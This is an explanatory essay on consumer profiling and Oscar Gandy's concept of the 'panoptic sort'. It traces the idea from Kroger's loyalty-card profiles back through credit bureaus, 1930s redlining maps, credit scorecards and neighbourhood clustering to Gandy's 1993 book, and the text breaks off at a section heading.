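# Consumer profiling and the panoptic sort: how personal data is used to rank people by predicted value, and the case that this is discrimination

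## What consumer profiling is and why it is called discrimination

Consumer profiling is the use of recorded data about people to assign each of them a trait, a category or a predicted behaviour. It is done by data holders, which are organisations that keep records about people and decide how to use them, such as retailers, lenders, online platforms and companies that trade in personal data. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation defines profiling broadly, as any automated use of personal data to evaluate a person, including their finances, health, preferences, reliability and movements. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, adds in *What is automated individual decision-making and profiling?* that the finished profile counts as new personal data about that person.

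Companies profile customers mostly to decide who should get an advertisement, a discount, a loan or a better price. Oscar Gandy, a communication scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, named the process the "panoptic sort" in a 1993 book and argued that its main harm was discrimination rather than lost privacy. Discrimination is a strong word for a process that often only determines who gets a grocery coupon. Whether it fits depends on how companies use purchase data to decide who gets the coupon, and on what one means by discrimination.

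### From a purchase to an offer

Hazem Salem, an electrical engineer in Happy Valley, Oregon, lives a few blocks from a Fred Meyer supermarket owned by the grocery chain Kroger. He occasionally goes there for oat milk and a brand of ice cream he can't find elsewhere, but buys most of his family's food at a cheaper shop farther away. He belongs to Kroger's free loyalty programme. A new Oregon law lets residents see what data companies hold on them, so he asked Kroger for his file. Consumer Reports' *Inside Kroger's Secret Shopper Profiles* examined the 62-page file in 2025.

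When a member shows a card or types in a phone number at the till, the store adds the purchase to that member's file. Data produced as a by-product of buying, calling, browsing or using a service is called transaction-generated information, or TGI. Tavani's *Transaction-Generated Information and Data Mining* traces the idea to a 1983 book by David Burnham and contrasts TGI with older kinds of record. People who fill in a census form know that they are giving someone information, but drivers who pass an electronic toll plaza seldom consider that a computer has just stored the exact time.

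The company then has to link the record to a person or household. In shops it can do this with a loyalty card, since a till receipt alone identifies nobody. Kroger attaches each purchase to a household identifier, according to The Markup's *Forget Milk and Eggs* (2023), and says that 96 percent of purchases involve a loyalty card. Online, a browser cookie or the email address from a checkout page provides the link. Staff at the FTC (2025), the US consumer-protection agency, studied documents from six firms that supply pricing and customer-sorting tools, including Mastercard and McKinsey, and found that some of the tools use such an identifier to merge data from separate sources into one profile. Companies can then keep adding data from other sources. Kroger buys some of its demographic data from outside suppliers, and its data subsidiary, 84.51°, has advertised "over 2,000 variables on customers".

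Salem's demographic data was mostly wrong. His file listed him as a woman in a household of two, with a high school education and an income of about $66,000. He is a man with a wife and child, a college degree and a six-figure salary. The file also rated him 6 out of 7 for his likelihood of taking a cruise, which he has no wish to do. A rating like this is a score, a number that ranks a person by predicted behaviour such as taking a cruise, repaying a loan or leaving for a competitor.

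Kroger had also put him in a segment called "non-loyal". A segment is a named group of consumers, built by an analyst, whose members get the same treatment. Kroger keeps its criteria secret, but the FTC staff found that retailers can measure loyalty by how often people shop and how much they have spent over time, and that the tools also sort people by the total revenue a retailer expects from them. So a label that sounds like a description of character can serve as an estimate of how much revenue someone will bring in. *Lessons From The Panoptic Sort* (2022) quotes Gandy's general point from 1993 that "classification always includes an assessment, whether expressed or not".

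In the last step, Kroger sends members discounts every week by email and through its app. Consumer Reports concluded that a "non-loyal" shopper is likely to get fewer of the best ones. Kroger replied that it personalises only discounts, never the underlying prices, and that past purchases matter most. Its statements about demographic data are hard to reconcile. It told Consumer Reports that such data can help "filter our audiences". But NewsChannel 5's *Consumer Reports look at the real prices of store loyalty programs* carries a fuller statement, in which Kroger says it does not rely on the demographic data it gets from outside suppliers and so takes no steps of its own to correct it. Nobody outside Kroger can tell whether Salem ever missed a coupon because of the wrong salary. It is reasonable to infer that the label had that effect, but Consumer Reports did not measure it.

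A different company might have treated the same shopper the opposite way. FTC staff describe a hypothetical pharmacy that leaves its regular customers out of a promotion because they will probably buy anyway, and sends discount codes to occasional buyers who may be drifting away. Some invented numbers show why this pays. Suppose an item earns the shop $2 and the coupon takes off $1. If the coupon raises a regular customer's probability of buying from 0.9 to 0.95, it lowers the shop's expected profit from $1.80 to $0.95. If it raises an occasional buyer's probability from 0.1 to 0.4, it increases expected profit from $0.20 to $0.40. The coupon is worth sending only if it changes the customer's behaviour enough to make up for the discount. A loyal customer may therefore get a discount from one shop and not from another, because a customer's rank depends on the data holder's aim as much as on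 anything the customer has done.

Firms profile customers because they expect it to raise income and cut the cost of setting prices and running promotions. Several suppliers in the FTC study said their tools raised revenue by 2 to 5 percent, though these figures come from the companies selling the tools. Customers can gain discounts, offers that suit them and quicker decisions. Nordqvist (2026), in *Personalized grocery prices could help most shoppers while costing others more*, reports a simulation based on one US supermarket's loyalty-card records. Personal prices left 84.1 percent of shoppers better off in the simulation, but the rest lost more in total than those shoppers gained.

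### Three meanings of one word

To discriminate can simply mean to tell things apart. All profiling does this, and its suppliers advertise the fact. Gandy (2011), in *Consumer Protection in Cyberspace*, called the statistical tools behind it "discriminatory technologies" because discrimination "is what they are designed to do". In his account, identification establishes who a person is, while classification establishes what kind of person they are. The most important distinctions are those a company uses to assign an economic value. Discrimination in this sense is not an accusation. A shop that can tell vegetarians from meat eaters, for example, can avoid sending vegetarians vouchers for ham.

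In everyday speech, "discrimination" usually means treating people worse out of hostility to their race, sex or religion. Gandy deliberately set this meaning aside because he was writing about systems that produce unequal results without malice, and increasingly without a person making the choice.

His own subject was statistical discrimination, which is judging a person partly by the average of a group the decision-maker has put them in. In an imaginary example from Tavani, a young executive has a spotless credit history. A data-mining program, which searches large sets of records for patterns nobody would otherwise notice, matches the executive with people who tend to start a business within three years and go bankrupt within five, so the lender now sees a high risk. Every fact in the file may be correct, and the forecast may be right about the group as a whole, but the executive has not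 missed a payment and will still pay more or get no loan. Economists have a formal model of why a firm with no ill will would act this way, and Gandy later wrote at length against using that model to defend the practice.

Analysts' segments differ from groups such as women or religious minorities, whose members know that they belong and can organise. Gandy's example of a group that has organised is older Americans, who have a powerful lobby in AARP, the association for retired people. People in analysts' segments rarely have anything similar. Gandy said in an interview, the Annenberg School for Communication's *The Panoptic Sort*, that many of today's threats reach people through membership of groups that algorithms have identified and "about which we are largely unaware". Salem learned that he was "non-loyal" only because he lived in a state whose law let him find out.

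Segments can also track the familiar groups without naming them, through a proxy, which is a permitted variable that stands in for a forbidden or unobserved one. A postcode, for example, can stand in for race. Dwork and Mulligan (2013), in *It's Not Privacy, and It's Not Fair*, imagine a system that gives a discount to anyone who shops for free weights and men's shirts. The rule doesn't mention sex, but in practice the discount goes to men and not to women, and the designers may never notice.

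American civil rights law distinguishes two ways of reaching such a result. Disparate treatment is less favourable treatment of a person because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. The claimant has to show intent, from direct or circumstantial evidence. Disparate impact is the disproportionate harm that a formally neutral rule does to a protected group. It requires no proof of intent, but the decision-maker can defend the rule, typically as a business necessity.

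A shop that withheld a discount from women because they were women would be practising disparate treatment, while the free-weights rule is at most disparate impact. Gandy thought the disparate-impact doctrine was weak in practice, because American companies had generally escaped liability by claiming business necessity and offering token evidence. Whether the doctrine applies to lending at all is now disputed. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator for consumer credit, removed disparate impact from its rules in 2026. The bureau holds that the credit-discrimination statute does not permit tests based on effects, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule*. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B* cites fifty years of contrary authority from Congress, courts and regulators.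 The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community-development association sued on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

Both legal terms are narrower than what Gandy had in mind. They apply only to groups listed in a statute, and no statute lists people judged likely to go bankrupt within five years, so the profiling that critics call discrimination is often legal.

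### What a company knows and what it does

When Salem saw his file, he found it "creepy how much they assume to know about me". This is the privacy complaint, which concerns what a company knows or believes about a person, how it found out and who else gets to see it. Kroger acknowledged that his data may have gone to more than 50 other companies, including two tobacco companies and one of the country's largest data brokers. The Markup also found that searching for a pregnancy test on Kroger's website sent the product's name and a user ID to Meta, Google and other companies. The usual remedies for this complaint are to tell people about the collection, ask their consent, and let them inspect, correct or delete what the company holds.

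The discrimination complaint concerns what the company does with the data, and Salem's case shows how this differs from complaints about accuracy or consent. Suppose Kroger corrected every error in his file, and he had agreed to the collection of every line. He would still be "non-loyal", because he does shop elsewhere, which was one of the few things Kroger had got right. His discounts would presumably stay the same. Dwork and Mulligan make the general point that whether a company got its information with permission has no bearing on whether its classifications put anyone at a disadvantage. Gandy took a similar view in *Oscar Gandy Interview*, telling the privacy scholar Daniel Solove that he was in "a rather small minority" who worry less about the collection of data than about its users and uses.

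This does not mean that anyone has wronged Salem. He earns a good salary, chose the cheaper shop, and loses some discounts on groceries. The complaint is stronger when the same procedure is used for credit, housing or insurance, and when it affects people who are already disadvantaged, because one refusal can then help cause the next. David Friedman, a law professor at Willamette University, told Consumer Reports that grocery data is also "very clearly widening the gap" between richer and poorer households. That claim needs a measurement to support it, and the article does not give one.

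Privacy remedies can help a little. A shopper can have a false entry removed, and a company cannot sort people by a fact it never collected. But Gandy pointed out that although a customer can prove she paid a bill, she cannot prove that a forecast of her future defaults is mistaken, especially when the formula is a trade secret. Consent also offers limited protection, because a company can use data from people who agree to share it to predict the behaviour of people who never agreed. Gandy's example was the representative survey, in which a few thousand willing respondents reveal strategic information about everyone who resembles them.

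Sometimes the two aims conflict. The shop can't discover that its free-weights discount goes to men unless it knows which customers are men. If it refuses to record sex, it protects its customers' privacy but can't check its own rule for bias. Dwork and Mulligan conclude that rooting out this kind of bias "requires more data", so one set of laws may not answer both complaints. Gandy still wanted regulators to use privacy law to reduce inequality, and to judge a system by its effects on groups as well as by its handling of individual records.

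The two complaints also need different evidence. Salem could document a loss of privacy by himself, using the file he received after one request. To show discrimination, he would need to know which offers Kroger sent to other shoppers and something about those shoppers' sex, race and income, but his right of access covers only the data about him.

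## Credit files, scorecards and neighbourhood clusters before 1993

Salem got his file from Kroger because a new state law entitled him to it. Americans have had a similar right to their credit files since 1970, because credit bureaus kept records on much of the population long before supermarkets did. By 1993, when Gandy's book came out, lenders had been grading neighbourhoods for about sixty years and scoring applicants for more than thirty. Direct-mail companies had sorted British and American neighbourhoods into types to guess from a household's address what it would buy.

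### Credit bureaus and the 1970 act

The first American organisations that tracked consumers' creditworthiness appeared in New York around 1870, according to the magazine Financial History, and by 1890 they operated in towns across the country. Some only circulated blacklists of debtors, while others rated the population of an entire city.

The Retail Credit Company, which opened in 1899 and renamed itself Equifax in 1975, held files on millions of Americans by the 1960s, as the journalist Simson Garfinkel recounts in *Separating Equifax from Fiction*. The files listed unpaid loans, late payments and changes of address, but they also contained gossip. Alan Westin, a professor at Columbia University, complained in the New York Times in March 1970 that a file might cover someone's marital troubles, childhood, sex life and political activities. Lenders treated such details as evidence of character,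 reasoning that a man who beat his wife probably wouldn't repay a loan.

Garfinkel writes that many people had no idea the credit files existed, whereas *Financial History* (2017) maintains that Americans had always known lenders looked into their lives and did not mind until the late 1960s. Computers helped change this attitude. In 1966 a congressional committee investigated a plan to let federal agencies share statistics through a single database. The plan failed, but the historian Josh Lauer describes in *Database Panic* how the hearings drew attention to the credit bureaus, which were beginning to computerise their own files. Westin warned that computerised files would make it harder for people to escape past mistakes or move away and start again.

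Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act in October 1970. Bureaus could now release reports only for certain purposes, mainly decisions about credit, insurance and employment. They had to follow reasonable procedures to keep reports accurate, and they had to drop most unfavourable entries after seven years. A lender or employer who turned someone down because of a report had to name the bureau that supplied it, and the person could then find out what the file contained and dispute mistakes. *U.S. moves to curb prying*, a 1971 newspaper article, described these rights along with an objection from the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, who thought nobody could properly check "soft data", such as opinions about a person's character.

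The act regulated credit files but left the decision to lend to the bank. It could still refuse someone credit because of an accurate entry, and it did not have to reveal how much weight it gave each entry.

Accuracy was still in dispute twenty years later. In 1991 a study paid for by the bureaus' trade association found errors serious enough to affect a credit decision in fewer than 1 percent of files. That year a mortgage-reporting firm examined 1,500 reports and found errors in 43 percent. Equifax objected, fairly, that the 1,500 were not a random sample. The 43 percent also included minor errors, such as a wrong address, that the lower figure left out. Neither figure measures how many people were denied a loan because of a mistake. Garfinkel's wife found five damaging errors in her own file, including a student loan marked delinquent for months when her payments should have been deferred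 because she was in graduate school. All three national bureaus had the same errors, so a lender who checked one bureau against another would not have noticed them.

### Neighbourhood grades and mortgages

In the 1930s two new federal agencies began to grade neighbourhoods as well as applicants. The Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC), which Congress created in 1933, bought more than a million troubled mortgages and refinanced them on easier terms. In 1935, with about 90 percent of its lending done, it started to map more than 200 cities. Its staff consulted local property professionals and graded each neighbourhood from A (green) to D (red). Their forms included an entry for the "infiltration" of Black or foreign families. "Redlining" later became the usual word for denying people credit or services because of where they live, especially in Black neighbourhoods.

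In *The HOLC Maps*, Fishback, LaVoice and colleagues (2023) matched the maps of nine large cities with census records. More than 95 percent of Black homeowners lived in the red D zones, but 92 percent of the homeowners in those zones were white. A lender who avoided these zones would have excluded almost every Black homeowner without needing to mention race, while turning away far more white homeowners than Black ones.

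By the same study's estimate, the mapmakers' own bias explains at most 4 to 20 percent of this concentration. Most Black families lived deep inside areas that were already poorer, and the boundaries followed real differences. In 1930, before the maps existed, house prices were 9 percent lower on what would become the D side of boundaries between C and D areas. But the grades still reflected discrimination, because restrictive covenants, job discrimination and threats of violence had confined Black families to those areas, and the mapmakers recorded the result as lending risk.

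The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which began work a year after the HOLC, had more influence on who could get a mortgage. It insured loans from private lenders, who in return had to offer lower interest rates, longer terms and smaller deposits. The agency had destroyed its records of where the loans went, so for *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s* (2021), Fishback, Rose and colleagues reconstructed more than 16,000 HOLC and FHA loans from county land records. In Greensboro, North Carolina, which had about 1,300 Black homeowners, they found one FHA-insured loan to a Black borrower. They found none in Peoria, Illinois, and 25 in Baltimore, where 11 of the borrowers lived in Morgan Park, a well-off neighbourhood whose covenants barred white residents. The HOLC had lent much more widely, and about 10 percent of its Baltimore borrowers were Black, compared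 with 4 percent of the city's homeowners.

The law required the FHA to insure only "economically sound" loans, and the agency interpreted this as ruling out neighbourhoods whose racial make-up might change. Its officials believed that house prices fell when Black families moved into white areas. Fishback and colleagues accept that this was true at the time, but think the agency's policy probably made the fall worse. If so, the FHA was judging applicants by a forecast that its own refusals helped make true. It could instead have followed the savings and loan associations, whose leaders held the same beliefs but kept lending in such areas and adjusted deposits and repayment periods to the risk.

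Researchers still disagree about whether the HOLC maps did harm of their own. Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder (2021), in *The Effects of the 1930s HOLC "Redlining" Maps*, found that the maps reduced home ownership and house values and increased segregation in later decades. They compared neighbourhoods near map boundaries, and got broadly similar results from cities on either side of the population cut-off for being mapped. But the HOLC had nearly finished lending by the time it drew the maps, so they could have had this effect only if someone else used them. According to Fishback and colleagues, the evidence that private lenders saw the maps is "extremely weak". Reaves, Newton and colleagues (2026), in *How the Federal Home Loan Bank Board Shared Home Owners' Loan Corporation Maps With Private Industry*, argue that the HOLC's parent body did share them and knew how lenders would use them.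 Lenders could also have learned the method without seeing the government's own maps, because the board held mapping workshops with several hundred institutions, according to The Metropole's *Pair HOLC Maps with FHA Maps to Tell a More Complete Story* (2023). The FHA's exclusions began before the HOLC had drawn any maps, so they don't depend on whether lenders saw them.

### How a scorecard works

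A scorecard turns the answers on a loan application into a single number. The economist David Durand showed in 1941 that statistical methods could help separate good instalment loans from bad ones. In 1956 the engineer Bill Fair and the mathematician Earl Isaac founded a company that sold scoring systems to lenders. To make a scorecard, an analyst takes several thousand old loans, marks each as good or bad, works out which answers went with repayment, and gives those answers more points. A clerk or a computer then adds up the points for each new applicant and compares the total with a cut-off.

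Here is an invented card, on which everyone starts with 500 points.

| Question | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Housing | Owns home | 50 |
| | Rents | 30 |
| Time in present job | Five years or more | 45 |
| | One to five years | 30 |
| | Under one year | 10 |
| Existing debts | None | 50 |
| | One or two | 40 |
| | Three or more | 15 |

A tenant with three years in the same job and one existing debt scores 500 + 30 + 30 + 40 = 600. Suppose the lender has scaled the card so that at 600, 30 borrowers repay for each one who defaults, and every additional 20 points doubles those odds. The tenant's predicted default rate is then 1 in 31, or 3.2 percent. A homeowner whose other answers are the same scores 620, which means odds of 60 to 1 and a predicted default rate of 1 in 61, or 1.6 percent.

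The general formula for this scale is:

score = 501.9 + 28.85 × ln(odds)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The multiplier, 20 divided by ln 2, makes each doubling of the odds worth 20 points, and the constant puts odds of 30 to 1 at a score of 600. Because the score uses a logarithm, the clerk can add points instead of multiplying odds. On this card, owning a home doubles an applicant's odds of repaying, whatever the other answers.

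The cut-off depends on how much the lender gains from a good loan and loses on a bad one. If a good loan earns $100 and a bad one costs $2,000, the lender needs at least 20 good loans for each bad one, which corresponds to a score of about 588. The tenant with 600 points gets the loan. If the same tenant had just changed jobs, they would score 580 and the lender would refuse, even though 15 out of 16 people with that score would repay. This is statistical discrimination, because the lender refuses all sixteen to avoid losing money on them as a group.

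Analysts also build scorecards using only data on people who got loans. If earlier loan officers refused nearly everyone from one part of town, the analyst has few records of how people there repay. Analysts have methods for guessing how rejected applicants would have repaid, but the lender can check those guesses only by lending to some of those applicants.

### Whether scoring replaced prejudice

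Before credit scoring, a loan officer read the applicant's file and decided whether to lend. In the early 1970s lenders commonly discounted a wife's income or asked for her husband's signature. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibited credit discrimination by sex or marital status. Congress amended it in 1976 to add race, colour, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance, and to give rejected applicants a right to know why. The Federal Reserve's rules under the act allowed lenders to use age as a factor in a statistically sound scoring system, provided the system did not penalise the elderly.

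The act did not tell lenders which other facts they could use. A white woman who lived in a mostly Black part of Atlanta sued the oil company Amoco after it refused her a credit card. Amoco's scoring system included a rating of her ZIP code, based on the company's past experience with customers there. She lost in 1980 because the court found that she had not shown that the ratings counted against Black applicants more than others.

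The main defence of scoring is that a scorecard gives the same points for the same answers, whoever fills in the form, whereas a loan officer can act on a dislike of the applicant. Human judgement did leave room for this. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston studied mortgage applications from 1990 and found that lenders had refused 28 percent of Black and Hispanic applicants and 10 percent of white ones. Differences in finances, work and neighbourhood explained more than half of the gap, but about 8 percentage points remained. Critics found errors in the data and disputed the size of the remainder. In 2002 researchers at the mortgage company Freddie Mac, assessing their employer's own automated system, reported that it predicted default better than human underwriters and approved more borrowers, especially from groups that lenders had served poorly.

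Defenders add that scoring widened access to credit by lowering the cost of vetting strangers. The share of American families with a bank credit card rose from 16 percent in 1970 to 56 percent in 1989. Scoring probably helped, but so did cheaper computers and looser limits on interest rates, and these figures alone don't show how much each contributed.

The main counterargument is that earlier discrimination shaped the answers on the form. Twenty points for owning a home count against families whom the FHA had kept from buying one, even if the lender means them no harm. The Federal Reserve reported to Congress in 2007 that the average credit score was about 54 for white Americans and 26 for Black Americans, on a scale from 0 to 100. It also found that scores predicted default within each group, and that the items in the model were not simply proxies for race. A score can therefore be accurate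 and still pass on the effects of earlier discrimination.

Removing a characteristic from a scorecard can hurt the group that the law is meant to protect. In 1976 Gary Chandler and David Ewert showed that a scorecard would accept more women if it took sex into account, which the 1974 act had made illegal. Low income and part-time work predicted default among applicants as a whole but were associated with good repayment among women, so a scorecard that ignored sex gave women lower scores for them.

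### Neighbourhood clusters

Direct-mail companies often knew little more than the addresses of the people on their lists, but the census published averages for small areas. Jonathan Robbin, an American social scientist, used these averages in the 1970s to create PRIZM, which sorted US ZIP codes into 40 types with names such as "Blue Blood Estates" and "Shotguns and Pickups". In Britain, Richard Webber developed ACORN, short for A Classification of Residential Neighbourhoods, which used much smaller census districts of around 150 households. Webber had earlier classified neighbourhoods in Liverpool to help public authorities find deprived areas.

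To build such a system, an analyst describes each area by census figures, such as the share of homes that are rented and the share of households with children, and puts the figures on a common scale. In one common method, a program picks some provisional centres and assigns each area to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of the areas assigned to it and repeats both steps until the areas stop changing groups. The analyst then names each group based on what its areas have in common.

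The clusters become useful to marketers once they are linked to purchases. Suppose 5 percent of all households take a wine magazine, but 12 percent do in one cluster. The cluster gets an index of 240, where 100 is the national average, and the publisher mails every address in it. This is a sensible way to spend a postage budget, although 88 percent of the households in the cluster do not take the magazine.

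Clustering assigns each household the average for its area, which may not match any household there. If five households on a street earn $20,000 and five earn $60,000, the average is $40,000, which none of them earns. In direct mail, this error usually means that someone throws away a catalogue. It does more harm when a lender uses the average, as Amoco did with its ZIP code ratings. Data brokers still sell segments built partly in this way.

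By 1990 companies were adding data about individual households. Manufacturers packed "product registration" cards with toasters and hair dryers, on which buyers answered questions about their income and hobbies. Firms such as National Demographics and Lifestyles tabulated and resold the answers. The supermarket chain Giant Food and the bank Citicorp were testing a card that recorded every purchase, as Garfinkel reported in *How Computers Help Target Buyers* (1990). A Pepsi distributor could use the records to send coupons to everyone who had bought Coke in the past three months.

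Credit bureaus had also begun prescreening, which meant searching their files for people who met a lender's criteria and selling the lender a list of them. According to Garfinkel's *Putting More Teeth in Consumer Rights* (1990), the drafters of the 1970 act had not anticipated this practice, and Congress had not changed the act in the twenty years since. Jean Noonan, an official at the Federal Trade Commission, told him that prescreening might eventually become the only way to get a credit card offer. That would weaken the act considerably, because people left off a list receive no refusal and so never get the notice that would lead them to check their file.

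### The protest against Lotus MarketPlace

In April 1990 Equifax and the software company Lotus announced MarketPlace: Households, a compact-disc database of 120 million Americans. For $695 a small business could choose a profile, such as single parents with young children within two miles of its shop, and print mailing labels for everyone who matched. The discs held each person's name, address, age, sex, marital status, shopping habits and estimated income.

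More than 30,000 people wrote to demand that Lotus remove their names, and some customers threatened to stop buying its spreadsheet program. Lotus and Equifax cancelled MarketPlace on 23 January 1991, before it went on sale. In their joint press release, which Steve Forrette posted online as *Press Release of Lotus Decision on Household Database* (1991), they said they had left out telephone numbers, actual incomes, credit data and purchase histories, and had offered people ways to remove their names. Lotus's chief executive, Jim Manzi, argued that MarketPlace would have helped small firms, which were often shut out of direct marketing by its cost and complexity.

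The protesters won, but the data stayed on the market. It was already widely available to businesses, as Garfinkel pointed out in *New Privacy Threats*, and MarketPlace would only have made it cheaper and quicker to use. Lotus had also designed the software to make it difficult to look up a neighbour's income by name. This addressed a privacy complaint about snooping but not the product's main use, which was to choose who would hear about an offer. People who had their names removed only ensured that they would not hear about it.

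In the summer of 1991, the affair also led Equifax to close a business unit worth $12 million a year. The company had hired Westin, its old critic, as a privacy adviser, and he told it to give up target marketing altogether. The Federal Trade Commission decided in 1993 that credit reports were not a proper source for target marketing, but Trans Union, a rival bureau, was still fighting to keep its marketing business in 1995.

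### Rule and Clarke on surveillance through records

The sociologist James Rule had already tried to explain what such record-keeping had in common with state surveillance. In *Private Lives and Public Surveillance* (1973), he studied police records, driver licensing and National Insurance in Britain, and credit reporting and the BankAmericard credit card in the United States. He compared each system with an imaginary society of total surveillance, asking how many people its files covered, how much they held on each person, how centralised they were, how fast information moved through the system, and how many points of contact it had with the people in it. According to the sociologist David Lyon in *The Electronic Eye*, Rule concluded that only limited "surveillance capacities" kept modern societies from becoming the one George Orwell imagined in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. If that is right,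 every improvement in computing brings them closer to it.

Roger Clarke, an Australian information systems specialist, coined "dataveillance" in 1986 for the systematic use of personal data systems to investigate or monitor people's actions or communications, and set out the idea in *Information technology and dataveillance* (1988). Clarke argued that computers were replacing costly physical surveillance with cheap, automatic checks on records. Clarke also distinguished personal dataveillance, which concerns particular people who have attracted attention, from mass dataveillance, which covers a whole population. A lender who checks a loan applicant's file is closer to the first kind. A credit bureau that searches all its files for promising customers is doing the second, because it checks people who haven't applied for anything.

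Clarke classed profiling as a mass technique, but he had little hard evidence about how organisations used it, since most of them did so secretly, as he explained in *Data Surveillance* (1995). Much of his fieldwork concerned governments, which matched sets of records against each other to catch people who had broken a rule, such as welfare claimants with undeclared wages. Someone who has broken no rule has little to fear from a perfectly accurate matching system, but correcting Salem's file would probably not have changed his discounts.

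## Gandy's The Panoptic Sort, 1993

Most writing about surveillance in the 1980s concerned governments, as Clarke's fieldwork did, and Gandy told Solove that this was why he wrote about companies. His book *The Panoptic Sort: A Political Economy of Personal Information* came out in 1993, when few people had used the web and the best commercial records belonged to credit bureaus, card companies and direct marketers. Gandy argued that these organisations all used the same process of identifying people, classifying them and estimating what each was worth. He thought the process hurt the poor most and was beyond reform.

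The word "panoptic" comes from an eighteenth-century plan for a prison. Scholars still disagree about whether a prison is a good model for consumer profiling.

### Bentham's prison and Foucault's reading of it

In 1791 the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham published a plan for a prison he called the Panopticon, from the Greek for "all-seeing". It had cells around the edge and an inspection lodge in the centre, with lighting and wooden blinds that let the inspectors watch the prisoners without being seen. Prisoners could never tell whether anyone was looking, so the only sensible course was to behave all the time. Bentham got the idea from his brother's workshop in Russia, as Lyon explains in *The Electronic Eye*, and he also recommended it for schools and the care of the sick. He wanted private contractors to run the prison for profit and hoped to become its first director. The British government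 turned him down, and apparently nobody ever built a prison exactly to his plan.

The French philosopher Michel Foucault made the Panopticon famous in *Discipline and Punish* (1975). Earlier rulers had punished people brutally and in public. Foucault saw in Bentham's design a cheaper and more discreet kind of power, which had since spread to schools, factories, barracks and hospitals. It worked because prisoners who thought someone might be watching would supervise themselves, even if the lodge was empty. The staff also kept a detailed file on each prisoner. These files helped them control the prisoners, which made it easier to learn more about them.

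Gandy made more use of the panopticon's record-keeping than of its inspection lodge, and his definition of the panoptic sort does not require people to feel watched. Zimmer (2006), in *Panoptic sorting…with a twist of lime*, quotes this definition. The panoptic sort is the collection, processing and sharing of information that people generate in their daily lives as citizens, employees and consumers, when organisations use that information to control their access to goods and services.

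According to Virgilio's *A Turn to Gandy From Inside The Panoptic Sort* (2022), Gandy's introductory chapter also draws on Marx, Weber, Ellul and Giddens. Marx's analysis of capitalism helps explain why companies would want the panoptic sort. A company makes money only if it sells what it produces, so it has reason to manage its customers as well as its workers. Personal information then becomes a commodity itself. In the late 1980s, a direct marketer could pay $45 to $100 per thousand names to rent a list of people who had responded to coupons.

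The German sociologist Max Weber had described how bureaucracies gain power by keeping records and applying calculable rules to them. Gandy thought that computers were adding to this power. The French writer Jacques Ellul used "technique" to mean the search for the most efficient method in every area of life, and believed that it spread whether or not anyone wanted it to. The British sociologist Anthony Giddens defined surveillance as including both the gathering of coded information and the direct supervision of subordinates, so the term covers the work of both a credit bureau and a factory foreman.

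These borrowings are hard to reconcile. If profit drives the sort, legal changes could make some uses of it unprofitable, but if Ellul was right about technique, legislation would hardly matter. Gandy wrote a chapter on data protection law, but his conclusion is much closer to Ellul's view.

### Identification, classification and assessment

Identification links a record to a particular person, as a loyalty card does at Kroger's tills. In *The Surveillance Society*, an article the book built on, Gandy (1989) pointed out that people often start these records themselves. Someone who opens a car park barrier with a magnetic card creates a record of the date and time. An office telephone system could log the number, time and length of every call. Manufacturers were printing bar codes on coupons to identify the customers who used them. A manufacturer that knew where a coupon was used and what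 the shop charged could also estimate how demand changed with price and income.

Classification puts the identified person in a group. Gandy's main commercial example was PRIZM, the American system of neighbourhood types, which by then covered 250,000 neighbourhoods. Political consultants used it to decide where to collect more data and where they could ignore the residents. Gandy also counted police and customs profiles as classification. These profiles put anyone who fitted them under suspicion, whatever that person had done. Customs and security agents were more likely to stop men of a certain age, skin colour and origin at airports. In the south-eastern states, police were more likely to stop certain models of car if the driver was Black or Latino.

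Assessment estimates what a person is worth to the organisation, or what risk they pose. Credit Bureau Incorporated, which had files on 142 million consumers, sold a rating called the Delinquency Alert System. It picked out people who had not missed a payment but whose spending and accounts suggested that they might. A lender could then cut their credit before they missed one. The book also includes an older example, which *The Digital Cage* repeats. The Spiegel Corporation was a leader in developing a "pointing" system for credit in 1934, seven years before Durand's study of instalment loans.

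In practice the three steps overlap. Gandy argues that classification always includes assessment because there are "no objective standards" for classifying people. People differ in endless ways, and whoever builds the categories must decide which differences count. A company chooses the ones that help it make money or avoid losses, as Kroger did with "non-loyal".

Gandy's argument is persuasive for companies, but less so for classification in general. Webber, who built ACORN, also had to decide which differences mattered when he classified Liverpool's neighbourhoods. But an authority looking for people who need help does not rank them by their value to it, and it might give the most to a poor area that gets little from marketers. Gandy needs only the weaker claim that classifications reflect the purposes of whoever makes them, which is enough to rule out the defence that a segment is only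 a description.

### Why the poor would become "damaged goods"

Gandy wrote that organisations increasingly treated the poor, "and especially poor people of color", as "damaged goods" to discard or sell cheaply to "scavengers in the marketplace". His language is angry, but ordinary commercial incentives can produce this treatment. A company that ranks people by expected profit has little reason to court those with little to spend, and may leave them off its mailing list. Other businesses profit from the people it passes over because those people have few alternatives. Gandy later cited marketers of subprime loans, which carry high interest rates for borrowers with poor credit, as an example of companies misusing information.

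This can happen even when the data doesn't include race, because addresses, credit histories and past purchases all reflect earlier discrimination, as home ownership did on lenders' scorecards.

A low ranking can also worsen a person's later records. A woman who cannot get an ordinary credit card may have to borrow at a higher rate. She is then more likely to miss a payment, which the next lender will see in her file. Gandy wrote that the system "identifies, breeds, cultivates, and reproduces failure", in a passage that Kate Crawford, a scholar of artificial intelligence, quotes in *Lessons From The Panoptic Sort*. Between 2009 and 2011 he developed this idea into a theory of cumulative disadvantage.

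"Identifies" and "breeds" are very different claims. A lender that turns down someone who would have defaulted anyway has identified a risk. To show that the lender helped cause the default, a researcher would have to compare similar people who did and did not get the loan. For the book, Gandy asked companies and consumers about their practices and opinions, so his research could not show whether being turned down makes people more likely to default.

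Gandy also objected that findings about past behaviour may not hold in the future and are therefore an unfair basis for such serious decisions. Credit scores predict default reasonably well, so Virgilio goes too far in thinking that this problem may make all predictive analytics useless, but their accuracy does not answer the objection about fairness.

### The evidence in the book

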